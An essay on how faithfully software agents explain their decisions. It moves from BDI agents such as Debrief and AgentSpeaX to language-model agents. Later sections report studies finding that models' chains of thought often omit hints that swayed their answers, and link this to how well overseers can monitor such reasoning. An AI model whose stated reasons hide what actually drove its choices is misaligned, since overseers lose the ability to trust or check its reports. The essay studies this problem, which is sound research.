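Some of the smaller effects may be due to chance. The difference in understanding appeared in one of six scenarios (p = 0.04), and six tests have a fair chance of producing one such result even if there is no real difference.

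A trial described in Kaptein's thesis found a similar drawback to explaining. For two and a half to three months, 48 children with diabetes, aged 6 to 14, used a tablet program in which an animated robot suggested activities, such as a quiz or a video. Each child switched between three versions of the program. In one, the robot gave its goal ("I want you to learn..."), in another it put the goal in emotional terms ("It would make me happy if you learn..."), and in the third it gave no reason.

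The children followed 23% of the suggestions that came without a reason, 7% of those with a plain goal and 11% of those with the emotional wording. The comparison included only 15 children. The differences between individual versions were not significant after correction for multiple tests, but the difference between suggestions with and without a reason was clearer (9% against 23%, p = 0.011). The children rarely asked for explanations.

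Kaptein suggests that the children may not have read the longer messages, or that being told what to learn may have made them stubborn. A third possibility is that some children read the explanation, decided they already knew the material and chose something else. In that case the explanations were working, and the drop from 23% to 9% would be a good result. Counting how often people follow advice doesn't show which of these happened.

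### Preference, trust, understanding and catching errors

The studies mostly measured different things, and a good result on one measure does not imply a good result on another.

| What researchers measured | Who measured it |
|---|---|
| Preference or perceived usefulness | Harbers and colleagues, Broekens and colleagues, Kaptein and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, Winikoff and Sidorenko, Kopecka and colleagues, Winikoff |
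| Trust | Winikoff and Sidorenko, Winikoff |
| Self-rated understanding | Winikoff, and the studies of the negotiation and block-delivery agents |
| What people did | Kaptein, and the study of the block-delivery agent |
| Whether people found errors | Taylor and colleagues, with VISTA |
| Whether people could predict the agent's next choice | None of these studies |

People who trusted technology in general also tended to trust the system in front of them, with a correlation of 0.46 for SAM, 0.52 for the pancake robot and 0.38 for the drone. More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. Winikoff describes the two systems as trustworthy, so a fall in confidence in them was a bad result. If the drone had made a mistake, the same fall could have been the explanation's main benefit. A study would need some scenarios with faulty behaviour to show whether explanations help people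 trust only the right decisions.

People's reports of their own understanding are also weak evidence. Trainees who practised with the simulated job applicant said that its explanations had helped them understand its motives. People who worked with the block-delivery agent understood its behaviour better when it explained itself, but their teams did not always perform better. Anyone overseeing an agent needs to know what it will do next and when it has gone wrong. Researchers could easily test prediction by showing people SAM's explanation of the bus ticket and asking whether it would have bought one if a bicycle had been available. People who understood that SAM was choosing the fastest route should answer better than people who had only seen the ticket.

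Many explanation methods have never been tested with people. In 2010, Harbers and colleagues knew of no empirical evaluation of the explanations from Debrief or from the Army systems that followed it. In a 2019 systematic review of work on self-explaining robots and agents, Sule Anjomshoae and colleagues found that a considerable share of the papers were conceptual or lacked an evaluation. Later work still has this gap. Davies and Esfandiari evaluated Ex-Plan on three logged scenarios. Mauri and Minor (2025) say in *Towards Explainable BDI Agents for End-users* that most of the newer methods are particularly useful to developers and researchers.

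### Why people may prefer an unfaithful answer

People who rate an explanation see the explanation and the action but not the decision that connects them. SAM existed only in a survey, and Kopecka and colleagues wrote their robot's goal tree without building a robot. Such studies are a reasonable way to examine wording and content, but the ratings would have been the same if the stated reasons had been false.

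SAM's valuing shows how this could mislead a developer. Suppose a company builds a real SAM that checks its plans in order and takes the first possible one, with the bus listed above walking. A faithful explanation would be that the bus came first in the list. Saying that the bus was faster, and that speed mattered most to the user, would probably get a much better rating. Winikoff's method reports no valuing if the programmer has marked the options to be tried in a fixed order. But if the programmer marked them as an ordinary choice, it would report that SAM preferred the bus. So an explainer can easily give the kind of reason that raised people's ratings most, even with no record of that reason.

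The children's program had a milder version of this problem. An activity such as a video could serve many learning goals, and naming them all would have made the message too long, so the program picked one at random. The video did serve that goal, but the goal may have had nothing to do with why the program suggested the video to that child. The emotional wording had even less basis, since the program produced "It would make me happy" by swapping a phrase in a template.

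Ratings can also reflect factors other than the explanation. In the study by Kopecka and colleagues, people with a more positive attitude to the robot rated every kind of explanation higher, including those that only restated the action.

A developer can still use ratings safely if the explainer first identifies from the trace which reasons affected the decision, then uses people's preferences only to choose among those reasons. For the SAM that takes the first possible plan, the explanation could then be that no bicycle was available and that the bus came before walking in SAM's list. Users would probably find this disappointing, but it would show them and the developer that SAM never considered which route was faster.

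## How faithful the explanations were

A SAM that takes the first possible plan in its list has a good reason to buy a bus ticket, since the bus is faster than walking, but it buys one because that plan was the first possible one. The philosopher Donald Davidson made this distinction for people in 1963. He held that a reason for an action consists of wanting to do a certain kind of thing and believing that the action is of that kind. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, quotes his observation that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. Davidson concluded that a reason explains an action only if it caused the action, in the ordinary sense of "cause". A faithful explanation of a software agent's action has to meet much the same condition.

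Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, gives the example of Amelie, who has two reasons to travel to Chicago, to meet Carol and to meet Steve, but goes only to meet Carol. For Davidson, the difference is that only the first reason caused the trip. Some philosophers, including Carl Ginet, reject this causal requirement. Ginet holds that it is enough for Amelie to intend, as she travels, to meet Carol, whether or not that intention caused the trip. Capraru answers that if reasons had no causal power, it would be a staggering coincidence that people so often do what they have reason to do.

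Whoever is right about Amelie, an engineer who asks why a program acted wants to know what to change, and for that they need to know the cause of the action.

### People who misreport their own reasons

People often give reasons that fail Davidson's condition. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which researchers posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it could have had an effect when asked directly.

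Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their decisions by judging what would be a plausible cause, not by remembering how they decided, so they are right only when the real cause happens to be plausible. In another of their experiments, students who had read a passage from a novel said that a description of a messy crib had increased the passage's emotional impact, although cutting the description made no detectable difference. Students who had read the shorter version predicted almost the same effect. The first group's reports about themselves were therefore no better than an outsider's guess, which makes them reconstructive explanations.

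Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people misreport their reasons in daily life. *Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 article on the stocking study, argues that sceptical readings of it mistake what introspection is supposed to be about. A shopper may well be right that one pair seemed best to her, but she doesn't know why it did.

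A stored record prevents the error Nisbett and Wilson describe, as long as the explainer reads the record instead of making up a plausible reason. Debrief also avoided the error, although Soar agents can't inspect their own rules. It varied the pilot's circumstances and checked whether the choice changed, much as Nisbett and Wilson did with their shoppers.

A record of everything the agent believed and wanted at the time doesn't meet Davidson's condition, because it doesn't show which of those beliefs and desires produced the choice. SAM's memory, for example, would contain the bus's speed whether or not SAM had compared any speeds. Showing what produced the choice is hardest when an agent has more than one sufficient reason.

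### The firefighter in the basement

Harbers and colleagues objected that Debrief worked out what the agent must have believed, even though several different reasons could lie behind the same action. They gave the example of a firefighter who searches a basement for victims, either on its own initiative or because its commander ordered the search. Both cases look the same from outside, but a commander who doesn't realise that the firefighter went down on its own initiative might give an order that puts it in danger.

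The harder version of the case gives the firefighter both reasons at once, each of them sufficient:

```
search the basement  <-  the commander ordered it
search the basement  <-  someone may be down there
```

A version of Debrief rebuilt for this firefighter would restore the recorded state, check that the firefighter still chose to search, and then remove facts one at a time.

| What Debrief removes | What the firefighter does | What Debrief concludes |
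|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Searches the basement | The decision can be reproduced |
| The order | Searches the basement | The order didn't matter |
| The possible victim | Searches the basement | The possible victim didn't matter |
| Both (a test that Debrief doesn't run) | Something else | |

Debrief would leave out both reasons, because neither was a critical factor by Johnson's definition. If the rules also required the firefighter to be at the house, Debrief's whole explanation might be "I searched the basement because I was at the house."

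Soar's learning wouldn't help. Suppose Soar traced the first rerun back to the order and stored a chunk with the order in its conditions. Removing the order would stop that chunk from matching and force a new rerun, which would store a second chunk with the possible victim in its conditions. Soar's memory would then contain both reasons, in two rules that Debrief couldn't read.

Removing facts in pairs would solve the problem when there are two sufficient reasons. A state with 40 attributes has 780 pairs, but Debrief could use the chunks to check most of them without a rerun. It could then report that either the order or the possible victim would have been enough. With three sufficient reasons, it would have to remove three facts at a time.

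Removing reasons one at a time does work for Amelie. As Capraru points out, if she no longer had a reason to meet Carol, she wouldn't go to Chicago, even though she would still have a reason to meet Steve. The method fails for the firefighter because the second reason is strong enough to lead to the same action without the first.

### The same search explained from a goal tree

In a goal tree, the firefighter's two reasons might look like this:

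```
handle the incident
    obey orders              if the commander ordered something
        search the basement
    look for victims         if someone may be inside
        search the basement
```

The search appears twice, so the method of Harbers and colleagues follows both branches up to "handle the incident" and reports the beliefs that decided the choice there. If orders take priority, the firefighter would say that the commander had ordered the search and that orders come before its own ideas. That answer is better than Debrief's, but it depends on which moment's beliefs the explainer uses. If the firefighter was already on its way down when the order arrived, an explainer that used the later beliefs would attribute the search to the order, although the firefighter had started it on its own initiative. Interrupted plans raise the same difficulty.

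The formal definition in Winikoff would give different answers depending on how the programmer had labelled the choice. Assume that the firefighter took the "obey orders" branch:

| Label on the choice | What the explanation would include |
|---|---|
| Choose any open option | The order, and a preference for obeying orders over looking for victims |
| Try the options in a fixed order | The order, with no preference |
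| Only one option can ever be open | The order, which implies that the firefighter had no reason of its own to search |

The third label would be wrong here because both conditions can hold at once, but watching the firefighter wouldn't reveal the mistake. Getting a faithful answer therefore requires checking the labels against the code that makes the choice.

### The same search explained from a trace

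A trace of the decision might contain these lines:

```
10:04:08  belief   someone may be in the basement
10:04:10  message  commander: search the basement
10:04:10  plan     obey orders   (trigger: the message)
10:04:11  action   go down to the basement
```

An explainer that works back from the action finds the plan that contained it, then the message that triggered the plan. It answers, "Because the commander ordered it." This answer is faithful, and it correctly leaves out the firefighter's own idea because no plan had used it.

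However, the faithful answer could mislead the commander. If the commander hears it, learns that the floor is about to give way and cancels the order, the firefighter goes down anyway, because the second rule still applies. The commander needed to know that the firefighter would search even without the order. Debrief's second experiment had found this, but Debrief would have discarded the finding because it kept only the facts whose removal changed the decision.

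A programmer could also write a single plan with the condition "the commander ordered it or someone may be down there". The trace would show that the plan ran and that the agent held both beliefs. Unless the log also recorded how the interpreter tested the condition, it would not show whether only one of the beliefs had triggered the plan, and the best explanation would cite both.

As stated, the criticism by Harbers and colleagues doesn't hold. Debrief recalled a state that it had recorded during the flight, rather than inferring the pilot's beliefs from its visible behaviour, and experimented only to find out which parts of that state mattered. If the firefighter had only one of the two reasons, the restored state would contain it, removing it would change the decision, and Debrief would name it correctly, provided the programmer had included orders and possible victims among the recorded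 attributes. The criticism does hold when both reasons are present and a log of plan selections gives an answer that Debrief would miss.

The removal test can also pick out causes that were not reasons. Davidson later described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope. The thought of letting go unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His wish caused the fall, but he didn't let go on purpose. Similarly, suppose the firefighter program's belief that there is a victim starts a long route calculation, and the delay causes the hose to shut off. Without the belief, the hose would have stayed on, so a counterfactual test would list the victim as a reason for shutting it off. A trace would show that no plan included shutting off the hose.

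### Answers that leave something out

Shortening a true explanation by filtering it can make it misleading. When someone asks "why X rather than Y?", Winikoff's contrastive method removes the goals that X and Y share and the preconditions of everything the agent did before X. Winikoff justifies the second step by assuming that X was the first action the person found surprising, so the earlier ones need no explanation.

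For example, when someone asks the coffee agent why it got its own staff card and not a colleague's, the short answer leaves out the agent's belief that Ann was not in her office. If Ann was there, the most important fact about the agent's behaviour is that this belief was false, and the short answer omits it. The person never asked about Ann, perhaps because they also thought she was out.

*AgentSpeaX* shortens explanations in another way, by removing any part of an action's precondition that an earlier step had already ensured. Winikoff and colleagues' published procedure seems to go wrong when a precondition offers alternatives. Suppose the firefighter may enter the basement if it has permission or hears a victim calling. It radios the commander, and that step's recorded effect is that it has permission. The procedure deletes "has permission" and skips that alternative because nothing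 remains of it, leaving only the other one. The explanation would then be that the firefighter believed it heard a victim, even if nobody had called. Stopping as soon as one alternative was fully ensured would fix this.

The main defence of filters is that the agent can work out the full set of reasons first and keep it, so a listener can ask for the rest and a tester can compare the full and filtered versions. Winikoff's filter is also an explicit function, so anyone can check what it removes. A safer interface would show how many reasons it had left out.

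### The deciding factor that nobody logged

Ex-Plan needs a log of every belief and goal the agent adds or removes, every plan it selects and every action it takes. Davies and Esfandiari also require the log to contain the text of each plan, with its trigger and conditions. They acknowledge that even an accurate log that met all these requirements would not explain why the agent chose one applicable plan over another.

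AgentSpeaX requires more, including a time-stamped record of the agent's beliefs and available plans. But it ignores the agent's internal actions unless someone has described their preconditions and effects. Suppose the firefighter picks the nearest room using an internal routine that nobody has described. The explanation for searching the basement could then include the possible victim but not the distance, even though the firefighter chose the basement over the attic because it was closer.

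Winikoff and colleagues present this as caution, and leaving a reason out is better than inventing one. But a listener can't tell when a reason is missing. Similarly, players of Full Spectrum Command had no way of knowing that its developers had removed the squad explanations.

Rerunning logged decisions would expose some of these gaps. If the firefighter sometimes makes different choices when given the same logged beliefs and goals, something outside the log affects the choice, such as a random number or a sensor reading that the code used directly.

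That test would miss the effect of the plans' order, because the order is the same in every rerun. To detect it, a tester would have to shuffle the plans and rerun the decision. If SAM then chose to walk, the order had determined its choice. This is still a counterfactual test, but it changes the program, whereas Debrief changed only the situation and so couldn't have found this kind of cause.

### Beliefs that come from a trained network

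Virtual firefighters inferred fires from smoke and sounds with a rule that anyone could read. A real robot would probably use a trained neural network to classify camera images, as in the design by Luckcuck and colleagues. Suppose the network mistakes a rolled-up carpet for a person. The robot goes down to the basement and explains that it believed someone was there. The explanation is faithful, because that belief produced the action. If the user asks why the robot believed it, the robot can answer only that it perceived someone, and it can give no further reason.

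Like the shoppers, the robot can now accurately report its judgement but not what caused it. Anyone trying to explain the network's mistake would have to find the cause from outside, by comparing many choices, as Nisbett and Wilson did.

Even so, the explanation helps an investigator locate the fault. The search plan worked as designed but the classifier didn't, so rewriting the plan would be a waste of time. If the robot also saves the image behind each belief, the investigator can see the carpet and change parts of the image to test which ones the network responds to.

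This defence weakens as the network takes over more of the decision. If the network reported only whether there was a person in the image, most of the reasoning would still happen in the plans. But a developer could train it to output "the basement needs searching" and store that as a belief. The explanation would then be "I searched the basement because I believed the basement needed searching", which is faithful but almost worthless, because it doesn't say why the basement needed searching. Clancey's doctors, who followed rules they couldn't justify, could have given a similar answer.

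Winikoff and colleagues warn that using language models to generate an agent's plans may make its behaviour harder to trace, because these plans lack a stable symbolic structure.

### Names that claim more than the code does

In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised researchers for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". He coined the term "wishful mnemonics" for such names (quoted in Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). A researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what they ought to show, and may mislead many people, including themselves. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something.

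Forty-five years later, Mitchell found the habit everywhere, for example in a claim by IBM that its Watson program understood context and nuance in seven languages. BDI languages are an obvious target, since "goal" is one of their basic terms. Here is the firefighter's rescue plan, slightly simplified, before and after following McDermott's advice:

```
save victim  <-  go to the house; carry away; update belief (no victim)
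G0034        <-  go to the house; carry away; update belief (no B0017)
```

The program would behave identically if the programmer replaced the goal's name with G0034 everywhere. But "I went to the house because I wanted to save the victim" sounds like a good explanation, and "because I wanted G0034" doesn't. The difference comes entirely from the reader's knowledge of what saving someone involves. The program doesn't check whether the victim is breathing, and this plan doesn't specify where to carry them. The program records that there is no longer a victim as soon as it finishes the carrying step.

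Defenders of BDI agents can reply that the structure is real even if the names are arbitrary. The firefighter adopts this goal when it believes there is a victim, gives it priority over the fire and drops it when it no longer holds that belief. The same is true of G0034, so calling it a goal describes its role in the program. Harbers and colleagues make the related point that an agent may only need to act as if it had beliefs and goals for us to understand its behaviour, but must actually reason with them for its explanations to be useful.

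This reply justifies "goal" much better than "save". A developer could test "save" in a simulator by counting how often the firefighter records "no victim" while the victim is still inside the house or has died. If this is common, the explanation should use a more modest phrase, such as "I wanted to carry the victim out of the house." The developer would need to know what really happened in the house, because the agent's own record repeats the same name.

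### What the developers tested

For each system, the table gives the source of its answers, one way they could be wrong or incomplete, and the tests its developers ran. One row covers the dialogue method from Dennis and Oren's *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* (2021).

| System | Source of the answer | Possible error | Test performed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debrief | Experiments on a recorded state | Lists neither of two sufficient reasons | Navy Reserve pilots judged its usefulness |
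| Full Spectrum Command | A log and a fixed menu | Offers no "why" questions | Soldiers rated the game, not the answers |
| VISTA | A record of the flight and separate knowledge about the pilot's design | Describes the design where the pilot departed from it | Twelve people looked for errors in the pilot's behaviour |
| Virtual firefighters | A goal tree and stored beliefs | Uses beliefs from the wrong moment | Instructors and novices chose the explanations they preferred |
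| The "why did you do that?" button | A log, linked by rules from the language's semantics | Omits why one applicable plan won | Developers commented on a trial with an aircraft program |
| Yan and colleagues' tool | A log, shown at different levels | Omits the belief behind a failed goal | The researchers planted a bug and traced it in the log |
| TriQPAN | A record that each decision writes | Repeats criteria that a programmer typed and didn't update | Two example agents |
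| Dennis and Oren's dialogues | Two traces, compared step by step | Misses the difference if one side reasons badly | Proofs and worked examples |
| Winikoff's contrastive answers | A goal tree and a trace | Reports a preference that the agent didn't have | Length, preference, trust and confidence |
| AgentSpeaX | A time-stamped trace | Ignores internal actions that nobody has described | A working prototype |
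| Ex-Plan | The text of the plans and a log | Finds no reason when a condition had never been true | Three logged scenarios |

None of these tests measured faithfulness directly. To do that, researchers would have to establish independently what produced each decision in a sample, then count how often the explainer named the right factors and how often it added wrong ones. No published study appears to have done this for agents with explicit goals and beliefs, from Debrief to the systems of 2026.

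The three Ex-Plan scenarios come fairly close to a test of faithfulness, because Davies and Esfandiari compared Ex-Plan's answers with the contrasts they expected. But they chose the cases themselves, and none of the three exposed the faults that appear when a condition was never true or when two plans apply at once. Alelaimat, Ghose and Dam include a step for validating the explanation process in *Mining and Validating Belief-based Agent Explanations*, but their task is to justify an agent's decisions after observing its behaviour. They assume that the agent has no explanation module and that the observations are unreliable, so their explanations are reconstructions.

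Winikoff's test used 1,000 random goal trees and no agent. For each action, the software built a trace that led to that action and assigned conditions consistent with it. This is a sound way to measure the length of an explanation, but it can't show whether the explanation is faithful, because no agent made a decision.

The same trees could support such a test if a simulated agent made the choices. Suppose a choice has three plans, each with an even chance of being open. The agent can act in seven of the eight combinations, and in four of those seven more than one plan is open. If the agent takes the first open plan and the explainer treats this as an ordinary choice, the explainer will report a false preference in four cases out of seven. A developer could find the real figure for a particular agent in an afternoon, since the agent's code determines the right answer.

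Winikoff and colleagues have a stronger argument for AgentSpeaX. They say it derives explanations from the plans the agent actually ran, so the explanations must be faithful to what the agent did. That should usually be true for the goals and conditions in those plans, but the argument is about the design and assumes that the trace is complete and the explainer has no bugs. Their printed procedure handles alternatives incorrectly, which is the kind of mistake that a few hundred test cases would have caught.

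The nearest direct measurement, in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026), concerns agents built on language models. People used annotated traces to check whether written accounts of an agent's behaviour matched what it had done. The study then compared their judgements with those of a language model that saw a structured summary instead of the trace. This kind of test can detect an account that describes something the agent didn't do, but not one that omits a reason the trace never recorded. A faithful summary of SAM's log could therefore still fail to mention that the bus came first in the list.

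## What recorded reasons offer for overseeing language-model agents, 2021 to 2026

Suppose the makers of SAM, the phone assistant that bought a bus ticket, replace its list of plans with a language model, a neural network trained to continue text. The new SAM receives a prompt that lists the user's ways of getting home. It writes "The bus is faster than walking and speed matters most to the user, so I will buy a ticket", and then writes the command that buys one. People in Winikoff and Sidorenko's survey liked this kind of reason best. But SAM no longer stores a ranking of options to compare with the stated reason.

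### One process writes the reasons and the actions

A BDI agent keeps its goals in one place, and a fixed interpreter reads them to select plans, so if a programmer deletes a goal, the agent stops pursuing it. The new SAM has no such interpreter. Its network produces the sentence about speed and then the command, one short piece of text at a time, computing each piece from all the text before it. The sentence can therefore influence the command, but the network might have produced the same command without it, for example because the bus came first in the prompt.

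Researchers call this kind of written reasoning a chain of thought. Unlike canned text, it can change what the agent does next, but it is not a trace, because no separate mechanism recorded it. Experiments are needed to test whether it accurately reflects how the agent reached its decision.

A language model also lacks a lasting store of commitments. Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026) point out in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* that a model works from a context window, the limited stretch of text it can take in at once. It has to infer from that text what it was doing and why, and it may reach a different conclusion each time. Small errors also add up, so a model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete a 30-step task without a mistake only about 4% of the time.

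### Planting a reason and looking for it

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether position affected language models, much as Nisbett and Wilson had with shoppers choosing stockings. They reordered the multiple-choice options in some prompts and suggested a wrong answer in others. According to the summary in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), these changes could influence the models' answers without any corresponding change in their stated reasoning. The shoppers had also given reasons unrelated to position.

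Later researchers turned this into a standard test, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sets out one version. The model first answers a multiple-choice question without a hint. The researchers then pick one of the other options at random and ask again, beginning the prompt with a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." They keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option, and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. The test is counterfactual, like Debrief's, but the researchers supply the cause themselves, so they know in advance something that a faithful explanation should contain.

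Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested such cues on three reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. When a cue influenced its answer, one of them, DeepSeek-R1, described that influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

Researchers at Anthropic got lower figures the same year with six kinds of hint. They reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a further experiment, in which Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles with hints that were either harmful or helpful. The results for this one model vary enormously:

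| Hints given to DeepSeek-R1 | Who tested it | How often its reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers to exam questions | Chua and Evans | 59% |
| Six kinds of hint | Anthropic | 39% |
| Harmful hints on logic puzzles | Cornish and Rogers | 94.6% |
| Helpful hints on logic puzzles | Cornish and Rogers | Under 2% |

Someone who tested DeepSeek-R1 with only harmful hints would conclude that its reasoning was nearly always faithful. The figure for helpful hints is probably more representative of ordinary work, where most of what influences an agent, such as a colleague's note or a search result, is meant to help. These models date from early 2025, and current ones will give different figures, but the figure for one kind of hint should still be a poor predictor of the figure for another.

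Chua and Evans also found evidence that training with a reward model may make models less faithful. A reward model is a second network that scores answers, usually by how much people would like them. The finding would fit the user studies of BDI agents, where the reasons people rated highest could easily have been false.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* points out a weakness in the hint test, which is that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose the professor's opinion leads the model to look for arguments in favour of B, and it finds a good one that settles the answer. The written reasoning did produce the answer, and it omits only what prompted the search. A model can also mention a hint that had no effect, so counting mentions can either understate or overstate faithfulness.

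This is a fair objection to calling every omission unfaithful, but someone overseeing the agent would still want to know that a stray sentence in the prompt had started the whole argument. *Lie to Me* reports that other researchers now separate faithfulness from "monitorability" for this reason. A model's reasoning can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out key factors.

Another way to test reasoning is to edit it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* lists four such tests from 2023 work by Lanham and colleagues. They had the model answer without reasoning, put mistakes into its reasoning, reworded it, or replaced it with meaningless filler, and then checked whether the answer changed. On the new SAM, a tester could change the sentence to "Walking is faster than the bus" and let the network continue. If SAM still bought a ticket, the comparison of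 speeds probably didn't produce the purchase, though the network might have corrected the mistake without writing anything down. Lanham and colleagues found that the results differed between models and tasks.

### Asking a model about itself

A chain of thought is a by-product of answering. An overseer could also ask a model directly about its internal state, and researchers can check the reply if they have put something into that state themselves.

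*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic (October 2025), tested whether models can report on their own internal states. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity inside a network that goes with a particular concept, added the pattern while the network was processing something unrelated, and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, identified the concept about 20% of the time. Such reports can therefore reflect what is going on inside the network, but an overseer who relied on them would miss most of it.

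*Self-Interpretability*, a 2025 experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, comes closer to the questions people ask BDI agents. They trained versions of GPT-4o to make choices, such as which flat or loan to take, using randomly generated weights for each feature. One version might give natural light a large weight and quiet a small one. When asked how much each feature mattered, the models reported the weights with reasonable accuracy, and further training improved the reports.

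These weights are valuings, and the researchers knew the true ones, so this is a kind of direct measurement that nobody appears to have made for BDI agents, whose valuings are much easier to read. But the researchers had deliberately trained these preferences into the models, so the result doesn't show that a model could report a preference nobody had intended.

Some omissions are much easier to catch. If an agent's final report doesn't mention that a file it needed was missing, an overseer can find out without access to the network's internal state, because the software that tried to open the file can keep its own record of the failure.

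### Putting a BDI agent's records into words

Some researchers keep the BDI agent, with its readable goals, and use a language model only to talk to people. *Let Me Talk to You!*, by Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, describes ChatBDI, a 2025 system that adds conversation to any agent written in Jason, a widely used BDI language. When it starts, ChatBDI sends each agent new plans that let it report its beliefs and plan library, without changing the agent's original code. When a user asks how an agent handles a goal, ChatBDI requests the matching plan from the agent, has a language model describe it, and shows the user the description.

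Gatti and colleagues tried this on the beer robot. When asked about the goal of the owner having a beer, ChatBDI explains the conditions and actions of every relevant plan. This accurately describes what the robot is programmed to do, but only a trace would show why it ordered more beer on a particular night.

The language model can also get the wording wrong. Gatti and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's intent "may be distorted", but they tested only translation from the user's English into the formal messages that agents exchange, not the reverse. Each message has a type, such as telling or asking, and some content. The software found the closest matching term in the agent's vocabulary 83% of the time, the right message type 64% of the time, and exactly the right content 25% of the time. Type and content were both right in 17.5% of cases. Better models did better on each part, and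 some errors were only wrong capital letters or quotation marks, which other software could correct.

Errors in message type are more worrying for anyone inspecting an agent. Sentences beginning with "Tell me" were a typical problem, because the language model could label them as telling when the user was asking. In Jason, an agent that receives a "tell" message adds the content to its beliefs, so a mislabeled question could change the agent that the inspector was trying to examine.

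A safer design uses the language model only to phrase reasons that a formal system has already selected. AgentSpeaX, which Winikoff and colleagues designed for Jason agents, adds two formal messages, AskWhy and TellWhy. A TellWhy message is defined to contain exactly the reasons that AgentSpeaX's rules derive from the trace. If a language model then put that message into English, another program could check that the text gave all of those reasons and no others. Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) split the work similarly for robots in *Blending Ontologies and Language Models to Generate Sound and Natural Robot Explanations*. A formal store of concepts and facts keeps the explanation logically consistent, and the language model makes it fluent.

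*Interactive Simulation-Based Learning Tools for Training Children's Helpline Counsellors* (Al Owayyed, 2026) describes Lilobot, a program that plays a bullied child so that volunteers can practise. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores the child's beliefs as numbers. If a volunteer asks "How does that make you feel?", the program raises the child's belief that the volunteer can be trusted. A language model matches each message to intentions defined in the program and writes the child's reply. In a small test with 12 messages containing 14 intentions, it correctly identified all 14, while the older rule-based matcher identified 12.

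When a trainee's message matches no rule, a component called Bypass has the language model write the child's reply directly, without updating the child's beliefs. If the message is a clumsy joke, for example, the language model might write a hurt reply while the stored belief that the trainee can be trusted stays as strong as before. An explanation based on the stored beliefs would then describe a child who trusted the trainee throughout. A log that marked every Bypass reply would at least show which replies were not based on the child's beliefs.

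Al Owayyed also measured how explanations affected people's understanding, in a separate experiment with 193 volunteers and a simulated child that did not use a language model. One version of the program gave the child explicit values, such as security, that influenced its choices. Another version also explained the child's state to the trainee in terms of those values. The volunteers then answered questions about the child, including what it would do next, for a maximum score of 12. They averaged 4.08 without the values, 5.38 with them and 5.51 with the explanations as well. Modelling the child's values therefore raised the average by 1.30 points, and explaining them added only 0.13.

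### BDI agents that ask a language model what to do

Other hybrids let the language model make part of the decision. *astra-langchain4j* (2026), which connects an established agent toolkit to language models, cites a survey that found little earlier work of this kind.

Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues, in *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, let an agent request a plan when it has none. Their test agent lives on a grid, can see the squares next to it and has the goal of reaching home. The software puts the goal, the agent's beliefs and its available actions into a prompt, and the language model replies with plans in a fixed format. The software adds these to the agent's library, and the agent continues as if a programmer had written them. A good set of plans would be:

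```
reach object  <-  object is here           |  do nothing
reach object  <-  object is next to me     |  move there
reach object  <-  object is not in sight   |  move in a random free direction; try again
```

Ciatto and colleagues ran the experiment five times with each of four models from 2025. The agent reached home in all five runs with GPT-4.1, three with Anthropic's model, two with DeepSeek's and one with Google's.

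This arrangement is better for explanation than the new SAM. Once a plan is in the library, the interpreter selects it in the usual way, with no further influence from the language model, so a trace can show that the agent moved north because home was immediately to its north. But the trace can't show why the agent has that plan. A language model produced it, and the prompt and reply are the only record of the reason.

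The generated plans also had more conditions than they needed, averaging between 1.5 and 2 each, compared with 1 in the plans that experts wrote for the same task. An explainer that cited every condition would list extra reasons. Each would be faithful in the narrow sense that the plan could not have run without it, just as the virtual firefighter could not have fetched the explosion meter without its belief about what the meter measures.

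The language model may also invent goals and beliefs that the agent has never had. DeepSeek's plans contained an average of 1.6 new beliefs per run. If a plan depends on an invented belief that nothing in the program sets, the plan will never run. If asked why it didn't use that plan, the agent would correctly answer that it lacked the belief, but this would explain little.

Ciatto and colleagues' software includes the names of goals and actions in the prompt, along with the programmer's descriptions of them, and the language model uses these to write plans. Renaming a goal could therefore change the agent's behaviour, whereas an ordinary BDI agent would behave the same. This answers part of McDermott's complaint, because the word "save" would now affect the agent's plans. A misleading description can also cause a bad plan, so the descriptions belong in the log.

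NatBDI uses a trained network each time it chooses a plan. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), the agent's beliefs and the conditions of its plans are English sentences, and a language-inference model judges whether a condition follows from the beliefs. If a trace records that the condition "the door is open" held, this means only that the network judged it to hold, and nobody can read why. The robot that mistook a carpet for a person had the same problem in its vision, and in NatBDI the problem extends to the agent's logic.

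Lawton and colleagues go further and have a language model write the beliefs, the goal and the plan. One of their test questions asks how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to run to the Moon. The model writes a plan to fetch his pace, fetch the distance, divide one by the other and round the result. Each step ends with a condition such as "denominator is known". Ordinary software checks that condition after the step instead of relying on the model's report that the step is complete.

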